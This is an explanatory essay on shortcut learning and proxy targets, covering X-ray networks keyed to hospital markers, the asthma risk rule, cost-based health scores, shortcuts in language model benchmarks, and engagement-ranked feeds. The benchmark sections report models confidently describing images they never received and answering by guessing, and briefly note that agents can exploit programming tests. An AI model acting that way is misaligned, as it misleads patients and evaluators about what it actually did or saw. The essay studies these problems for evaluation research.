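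The researchers checked some other explanations. Simpler networks had the same drop, and so did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result rules out the explanation that the new pictures simply showed less disease.

The researchers then mapped the pixels that most affected each prediction to find the cues the network used. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative picture. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent on the negative picture. It fell only to about 99 per cent on the positive picture, so other features must also have affected the prediction. Swapping random patches of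 the same size almost never had as large an effect.

Even the lower external scores may overstate how well these networks detect disease. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that learned this shortcut on one dataset could also use it on the other. DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the external performance came from shortcuts.

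How people assemble a dataset seems to affect which shortcuts a model can learn from it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays using networks that each look for a particular shortcut. It reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, although those three could still contain other shortcuts.

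### Does a local cue matter if the model stays where it is?

A hospital might reply that it doesn't plan to use its model in Indiana. If patients on one ward are more likely to have pneumonia, being on that ward is real evidence of pneumonia, and a doctor would consider it too.

This reply is largely right about the hospital cue itself. When every image comes from Mount Sinai, the cue is the same for all patients, so it cannot change how a model ranks them. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 there, and a network trained on Mount Sinai alone scored 0.802, so the cue did no visible harm to the ranking.

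Other cues vary within a hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The two places used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through them. A pneumonia model that used these differences could score higher at Mount Sinai while the scanners stayed in place. But the doctor already knows where the patient is, and orders the X-ray to look for signs of illness.

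Some misleading cues are common across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that detects the tube may work well at many hospitals but still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Asthma and the effect of treatment

Treatment can also mislead a model without appearing in its input. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project also tried a system that wrote its predictions as readable rules. One rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

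In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. Using the pattern to send them home would have taken away the treatment that made them appear low-risk.

The label in this case was correct, since the records showed who had died. The difficulty is that the risk in the records is an average over the treatments that patients received:

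$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,t)$$

Here $x$ describes the patient and $t$ is the treatment. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 4 per cent die, and that 30 per cent of the rest die. The average is 6.6 per cent, and a perfect model of the records will predict exactly that. The doctor who is considering sending a patient home needs something closer to the 30 per cent. (Even that figure would be too low if doctors had kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care.)

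The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they assumed the networks had learned other similar patterns, and the researchers had no good way to find them. They chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature one visible weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

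Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each part. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is harder to interpret. The model still showed the asthma pattern. It also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they left this for further investigation.

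Repairing the model so that it correctly raises the risk for asthma will tend to lower its score on a held-out test, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, while the hospital wants to decide what care to give.

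### Health costs in place of health needs

The asthma model predicted the right event under the wrong conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product that predicted a different quantity from the one its users cared about. US health systems used it to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The product used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs the following year.

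Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost is a reasonable first guess at need. But care for Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

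The researchers could show this because they had the scores, the training objective and separate health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They asked whether patients with the same risk score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$ regardless of race:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs, but Black patients were sicker. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Blood pressure and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were in worse health, so the result doesn't depend only on counting diagnoses.

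To estimate the gap's effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which aren't available at the time of prediction. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

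The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model's top group. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but their review did not remove the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9 per cent if those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score had been chosen.

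### Better fit and external validation

A better fit to the same data would not have fixed any of these models. Because disease rates differ between hospitals, knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia in the pooled X-rays, so training for accuracy rewards using it. More records of asthma patients in intensive care would make the estimate of their low death rate more precise. A perfect prediction of cost would reproduce the full difference in spending between Black and White patients with the same illnesses.

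Testing on data from other hospitals, which medical researchers call external validation, is better at revealing when a model relies on cues in the picture. It showed that the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks had inflated scores. But it works only to the extent that the cue differs between hospitals, and scores can also change for other reasons. Zech and colleagues note that a model may even score higher at a new hospital if the labels there are cleaner or the cases more obvious.

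The asthma model would probably have passed external validation at any hospital that also sends patients with asthma to intensive care. The cost model would have passed wherever Black patients face similar obstacles, if testers compared predicted with actual costs. People found the asthma rule because they could read it and knew enough medicine to doubt it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap by checking the scores against a second measure of health.

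According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning was a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and it also affects models for other diseases. The paper presents a free set of tools that check large X-ray collections before training and pick out images for people to review. These tools can catch a stray marker or an inverted image, but they can't detect from an X-ray that its label measures the wrong thing.

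## How can a model pass an exam without the skill it tests?

Developers compare language models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, much like exams. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because software can mark the answers instantly. The mark depends only on which option the model picks, so an exam can contain shortcuts just as a collection of X-rays can. Researchers look for these shortcuts with partial-input tests, in which they remove something that should be necessary, such as the question or a picture, and see how well a model does without it.

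### Half the question can be enough

An early example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It got about 67 per cent right on a popular dataset, where guessing would get about a third. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences had left clues, for example by often using words like "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. Poliak and colleagues found similar clues in several other datasets the same year, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

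A model that sees both sentences might still ignore such clues. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested which rules these models use. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share nearly all their words even though the second doesn't follow from the first. Models that did well on the usual test, including BERT, mostly answered that the second did follow.

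### Medical exams without the answer choices

Current models do very well on medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen of them, and the best scored 94.7 per cent on questions from the US licensing exam, compared with 87 per cent for human experts. The researchers then removed the answer choices and asked the models to write an answer instead. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer matched the official one. (A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of these verdicts and agreed with 49.)

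The main comparison covers twelve of the models and 2,576 four-choice questions from the licensing exam, Indian medical entrance exams and a question bank for exam preparation. Mean accuracy was 82.3 per cent with the choices and 50.9 per cent without them. Accuracy fell by between 24 and 40 percentage points for every model.

Some of that drop is just the loss of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50.9 per cent of the questions and picks at random among the four choices on the rest. With the choices in front of it, the model would score

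$$50.9+\tfrac{1}{4}\,(100-50.9)\approx 63.2$$

Both averages cover the same models and questions, so we can compare this figure directly with the 82.3 per cent that the models scored, which is 19 points higher than guessing would produce. Even a model that always ruled out two of the three wrong choices and guessed between the remaining two would only reach about 75 per cent. To reach 82.3 per cent, a model has to get 64 per cent of the questions right that it can't answer without seeing the choices. The choices must therefore often help it recognise the answer or work it out.

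However, not all of those 19 points reflect missing medical knowledge, because some exam questions make little sense without their choices. One of the Indian questions asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and nobody could guess which of the many true statements the examiners had in mind. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in the test. The largest drop, from 76.3 to 40.7 per cent, was on the Indian exams, which mostly ask for single facts.

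The models also wrote much less when they had no choices to compare. The study's cost records imply that they used about 2,200 tokens (fragments of words) per question in the multiple-choice test and about 700 in the open one, including the question. The three models that lost the most accuracy, two medical models named MedGemma and a small general model, Qwen 3.5 9B, each used about a tenth as many tokens per question in the open test. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the choices, but shorter reasoning could also explain the result. Shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because GPT-5.6 Luna cut its tokens by about 70 per cent and lost the least accuracy of all.

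Open questions are harder for people, too. A student who knows something about a drug may fail to recall its name but recognise it in a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not give people the questions without the choices, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to models. The lower score still matters for anyone who wants to use these systems in a clinic, because patients don't come with a list of diagnoses that is certain to include the correct one.

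### Have the models seen the questions before?

High scores could also come from contamination, meaning the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. The questions in this study are public and many websites copy them, so a model could have memorised them along with their answers.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the four answer choices and asking it to write the question. The best model produced a matching question 26.8 per cent of the time, and the weakest 9.3 per cent. In the ordinary multiple-choice test, the models averaged 88.4 per cent on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 per cent on those they couldn't. If they had done no better on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, their overall average would have been only about 1.3 points lower.

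Even this small advantage may not come from memory. Two model raters inspected 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge. Neither rater found a reconstruction that contained a distinctive detail of the original question, although the instructions had asked the models to keep their questions short and invent no details about the patient. The researchers also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to complete the wording. Only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word when the prompt named the benchmark, and 4 when it didn't. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. Some questions seem easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

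A model could still have seen a question that it can't reconstruct, so these checks don't rule out contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite an earlier experiment with clearer signs of contamination. Researchers hid one wrong choice from questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions on many subjects, and GPT-4 reproduced the missing choice word for word 57 per cent of the time. A wrong choice is much harder to infer than a right one, because an examiner could have written almost anything.

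In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for samples of questions from twelve general benchmarks to estimate how many are available to copy. They found 45 per cent of the MMLU questions nearly word for word. Ten models averaged 85 per cent on those questions and 75 per cent on the rest. But across all twelve benchmarks the average gap was only about two points, and in eight of them the models did slightly worse on the questions found online. The search also missed many questions that people could find by hand. Contamination may well inflate particular scores, but the effect varies a lot between benchmarks.

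### What the choices give away

A list of answers can reveal a lot about the question. Balepur and colleagues give the example of the choices Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might use real knowledge of the subject, reasoning that the question is probably about recycling and that the can is the only item people usually recycle.

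To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues had three models answer from the choices alone and also guess what the question was. They counted a question as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83 per cent of the questions from the choices alone, but only 6 per cent counted as having a shortcut. High choices-only accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a flawed exam. The 6 per cent could be too low, though, because a model that guesses the question correctly may still have picked its answer for some other reason.

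Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the choices alone, without seeing the questions. On held-out examples it scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing earns 25 per cent, and 83 per cent on a version of TruthfulQA with two choices per question. Right and wrong choices therefore differ in ways that a model can learn, though an ordinary model may not use those differences when it can also read the question.

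Adding more choices doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten choices instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. Guessing now earns only 10 per cent, but the trained model's score rose slightly, to 41 per cent. Some of the new choices are also faulty. Balepur and colleagues describe a question that asks how much an atomic number changes. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added choices, marked as wrong, is "does not change". A model that picks it loses the mark despite being right, so a badly written exam can also make a model look less skilled than it is.

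In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular clues affect ordinary models. They studied medical questions with images, starting with those whose correct choice was longer or more specific than the others. Examiners tend to write such choices because they want the right answer to be precise. They had GPT-5.4 edit the wrong choices to make the difference less obvious, leaving the question, the image and the correct answer unchanged.

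| Clue removed | Pairs of original and edited questions | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct choice is longer or more specific than the rest | 306 | −6.6 points |
| Only the correct choice gives a location, direction, range or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 points |
| Wrong choices stand out through words like "always", "never" or "only" | 101 | −3.5 points |

After the edits in the length experiment, models picked the edited wrong choice 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong choices 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder or more confusing, we would expect the extra mistakes to be spread more evenly. The edits might still have made a wrong answer more medically believable as well as longer. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to be medically valid.

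### Answering questions about missing images

Models can often answer questions about medical images without seeing the images. Thirteen model configurations that Wang and colleagues tested across six medical datasets averaged 62.6 per cent with the image, question text and answer choices, 54.0 per cent without the image, and 43.8 per cent with the image and choices but no question text. On average, then, the question text helped the models more than the image did.

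Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found the same thing in larger commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy on average.

That figure makes no allowance for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 70 per cent there with the images could keep about 71 per cent of its score by tossing a coin. A fairer measure subtracts the score expected from guessing, $c$, from both accuracies:

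$$\frac{a_{\text{without images}}-c}{a_{\text{with images}}-c}$$

On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five choices each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 per cent with the images and 43.9 per cent without them, so it kept 67 per cent of its score. Random guessing would score about 20 per cent. Correcting for that ($c=20$), the model kept 52 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

This isn't necessarily a shortcut either, because many medical questions describe the patient's symptoms and history, and a doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from the description alone. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, addressed this by having clinicians pick out 175 questions from picture quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that nobody should be able to answer without the image. For example, the text might ask only for the diagnosis. The researchers ran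 stress tests on these questions and on larger sets. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| What the researchers changed | Number of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the images from questions in *JAMA*, another medical journal | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Removed the images from NEJM questions | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Removed the images from NEJM questions that need them | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
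| Shuffled the choices, without images | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffled the choices, with images | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replaced all the wrong choices with irrelevant ones, without images | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Replaced all the wrong choices with irrelevant ones, with images | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swapped the image so that a different choice became correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

In the first test, the drop on the *JAMA* questions was small mostly because the questions, as clinicians judged them, were largely answerable from the text. In the second test, however, GPT-5 was given no images and still scored nearly twice the 20 per cent that guessing would earn on the questions that need an image. It may have remembered some of the questions, which are available online, or known which diagnoses tend to be the answer in quizzes of this kind.

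Gu and colleagues interpret the third test, in which they shuffled the choices, as evidence that models rely on the position of the answer. But after the shuffle, GPT-5 got only ten fewer of the 175 questions right without images and eight more right with them, a gain they suggest may be chance. The drop could be chance too, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also lost a few points without images.

The fourth test gives a clearer result. The researchers replaced the wrong choices one by one with answers taken from other questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell steadily to chance, so the original wrong choices had been helping it. With the image, the same change made the questions much easier, presumably because the irrelevant answers plainly didn't match the picture.

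In the fifth test, a model that looked at the new image should have changed its answer to match. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all lost between 24 and 34 points. The older GPT-4o gained 5 points, but it started at only 37 per cent. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, and there were only 40 of them.

The last test was of the models' explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. Some explanations supported a correct answer with details that were not in the image, or described an image that the model had never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked questions about missing images, the models they tested confidently described the images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. A plausible account of what an X-ray shows is therefore not good evidence that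 the model looked at it, and if an image fails to upload, a patient might receive a diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

To find out how high a model could score using text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with more than half a million training examples. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. It exploited patterns that the training and test examples shared, as did the network that learned where the stars and moons were. Other models may not use the same patterns, but a model can score highly on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

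### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

An obvious fix is to discard every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, removing any question that at least one of three models answered correctly this way. Only about a quarter of the questions remained.

Most of the discarded questions weren't necessarily flawed. If three models guess independently among five choices, the probability that at least one of them is right is

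$$1-0.8^3\approx0.49$$

so luck alone could remove about half of a perfectly good exam. The procedure also distorts what is left, by keeping only questions on which a model's best guess from the text was wrong. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 per cent on the full benchmark to 15.4 per cent on the remainder, with the images provided. That is worse than guessing among five choices. The likeliest reason is that the model still leaned on the text, which on these questions usually points to the wrong answer.

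Wang and colleagues combined this kind of filtering with repairs to individual questions to produce a set of 1,000 questions on which models scored 5.2 per cent without the images. A model with no clues would score about 20 per cent by guessing, so a score this low suggests that the selection process also tended to keep questions with misleading text. With everything provided, the models scored only 26.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues say the set has fewer shortcuts, but don't claim that it has none. Asadi and colleagues also warn against treating scores on their filtered benchmarks as absolute measures of a model's ability.

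### When guessing pays

An exam's scoring can also encourage a model to guess when it should say it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ averages $p$ points if it answers and zero if it doesn't, so guessing raises its average score whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most of the influential benchmarks score answers this way, and that this helps explain why models continue to state falsehoods confidently. Developers who select models by their benchmark scores will tend to favour those that guess.

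The scoring penalised GPT-4o, a more cautious model. When Gu and colleagues removed the images from questions that needed them, GPT-4o often refused to answer. They counted each refusal as an error, so its accuracy was 3.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent it could have earned by guessing. They acknowledge that refusing may have been the more appropriate response.

Another variation replaced one wrong choice with the word "Unknown". Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 42.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gained between 8 and 9 points, although o3's accuracy fell slightly. These models apparently treated "Unknown" as one more choice to rule out, rather than as the answer to give when they couldn't see the picture. Ruling it out was also the best way to raise the score, since "Unknown" earned no marks.

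Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the grader deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and still gives zero for "I don't know". The expected score from answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t=0.75$, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 90 per cent sure expects $0.9-0.1\times3=0.6$ points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 60 per cent sure expects $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ and should say that it doesn't know. A blind guess among four choices would cost two points on average.

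Such a rule could change how the models rank. GPT-5 was right on 66 of the 175 questions without their images. If it answered the other 109 wrongly, it would score $66-109\times3=-261$, while a model that refused every question would score zero. GPT-5 might have refused more often if it had been told about the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the exam's instructions to state the threshold. The rule also relies on models' confidence being reasonably accurate, because a model that gives every answer 90 per cent confidence will keep answering even if it is often wrong.

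### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend replacing multiple choice with a method they call answer matching, in which a model sees the question without any choices and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal used essentially this method when they withheld the choices.

Matching an answer to a reference is easier than judging it from scratch, because the marking model doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues demonstrated this on difficult mathematics questions whose answers software can check exactly. They measured how well each marking method agreed with the exact check on one model's answers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference and 0.98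 when it had one to match. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave the tested model credit for questions it got wrong when it had to produce its own answer.

Chandak and colleagues also marked answers by hand on two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with the human markers about as closely as the markers agreed with each other. Several models changed places in the rankings when they had to write their own answers, and benchmarks that looked nearly solved had more room for improvement. Evaluating models this way cost no more than using multiple choice.

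Answer matching works only if a question is specific enough to have one recognisable answer, so examiners have to remove or rewrite questions like the one about the baby tooth. For some tasks, a direct check is better than a reference answer. Programming benchmarks, for example, usually run a model's code against software tests, although agents can learn to exploit them. Answer matching removes only the clues in the choices, so a model can still use clues in the text of a question about an image or repeat a memorised answer. Guesses are less likely to be right without a list to choose from, but wrong guesses still go unpunished unless the grader deducts points for them.

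## What does a feed trained on engagement learn to show people?

Nobody can write down which of several thousand posts a particular person ought to see first, so social media companies rely on people's behaviour instead. They train a model on how readers responded to earlier posts, such as by liking them, replying or scrolling past, and rank new posts by how each reader will probably respond. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) call this engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They note that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

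### How a ranker scores a post

For a reader $u$ and a post $p$, the ranker estimates the probability of each action $a$, multiplies it by a weight $w_a$, and adds up the results:

$$S(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights.

In 2023, Twitter published a set of weights for its recommendation algorithm. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and Social Media Today gives a further 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. These figures are now out of date. They replaced an earlier set in which, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted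 as much as 27 reposts. The newer values come from the documentation of the training code. In the main code, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the weights are adjustable settings that default to zero.

Suppose the ranker has to choose between a friend's photo of a new puppy and a stranger's insult to the reader's home town. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability, puppy | Points, puppy | Probability, insult | Points, insult |
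|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.05% | 0.038 | 0.3% | 0.225 |
| Total | | | 0.165 | | 0.640 |

The reader is ten times as likely to like the puppy, but the insult scores almost four times as high. If every weight were 1, the puppy would win by 0.116 to 0.048. (The example leaves out other actions, including negative ones such as reporting a post.)

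Giving replies a large weight makes some sense. Replies are rare, so a small weight would hardly affect the order of the feed, and writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post. But people also reply when they are annoyed, and the ranker gives those replies the same 13.5 points.

### What is public about X's ranking in 2026

In January 2026 X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, published code for a new ranker adapted from its Grok language model. The ranker still predicts the probability of each action and combines the predictions in a weighted sum. X did not publish the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). A much larger release in August included parameters for weighing the signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether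 a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could exploit them.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's code, counts about sixty predictions for each post, including private shares, the number of seconds a reader will spend on it, muting, blocking and reporting. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick interprets a release from late 2026 as giving a like 0.708 points, a reply between people who follow each other 20 points, and a click on "not interested" −55.72 points. On those figures, a 1 per cent chance of a "not interested" click cancels a 2.8 per cent chance of such a reply. X has written labels that remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies, but Mick could not confirm that they were in force.

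In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a second model that searches for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim may hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. X has not disclosed how much weight it gives the new predictions compared with likes and replies.

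### How a feed comes to favour hostility

No term in the formula refers to anger, insults or politics. To see how such a trait can still affect the ranking, compare hostile posts with calm ones that are otherwise similar. Hostility raises a post's average score whenever

$$\sum_a w_a\,\bigl[P(a\mid\text{hostile})-P(a\mid\text{calm})\bigr]>0$$

Under the 2023 weights, one extra percentage point of replies counts as much as 27 percentage points of likes. A trait that raises replies by one point and lowers likes by twenty therefore moves posts up the feed. The model only needs to find some pattern of words and accounts that goes with more replies, so it can promote a trait such as hostility without having a concept of it, and without any engineer having thought of it. The model learns those patterns from the training data, which matter much more than the code, according to the Knight First Amendment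 Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

The company chose to measure engagement as a proxy for what people want to see, and hostility is a hidden proxy for engagement. Unlike the link between grass and cows, the link between hostility and replies may be stable. If it is, a more accurate ranker would find provocative posts more reliably.

Like the predictive-policing model, the feed produces its own future training data. When someone replies angrily to a post, the ranker shows them more posts of the same kind, which gives them more occasions to reply. Writers can also learn what earns replies and supply more of it, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

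### What the studies show about exposure

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's ranker changed people's feeds. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker had picked, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated both sets in a mixed order. The reverse-chronological set already reflects people's decisions about whom to follow, so those decisions can't explain a difference between the two sets.

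Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed, and more hostile towards their authors' political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case (based on the variation among tweets in the chronological feed). Such hostility appeared in 46 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Expressions of anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets, the largest increase of any emotion. But the ranked feed also showed readers more from their own political opponents, whose share of political tweets rose from 11 to 16 per cent.

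Twitter's feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Researchers got closer on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, led by William Brady and published in *Nature* in 2026. For the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was reverse-chronological, and the third reduced the influence of very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after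 it. The researchers designed the engagement ranker to resemble those of X and Meta, but it was not either company's system, and Bluesky's users lean left.

Ranking can change more than hostility. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected up to 100 posts from each of two feeds for several hundred American users in the summer of 2023.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
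|---|---|---|
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts with conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Posts with liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average number of likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The biggest change was the loss of more than half the posts from news organisations. The conservative tilt was smaller but appeared for everyone, including Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues can't tell whether readers' behaviour or the company's choices caused the tilt, and they warn that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they cite earlier research that found a rightward tilt in Twitter's algorithm well before Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the only explanation.

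In a study published in August 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked whether the feed fits what people say they care about. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 715 X users filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values, but posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them.

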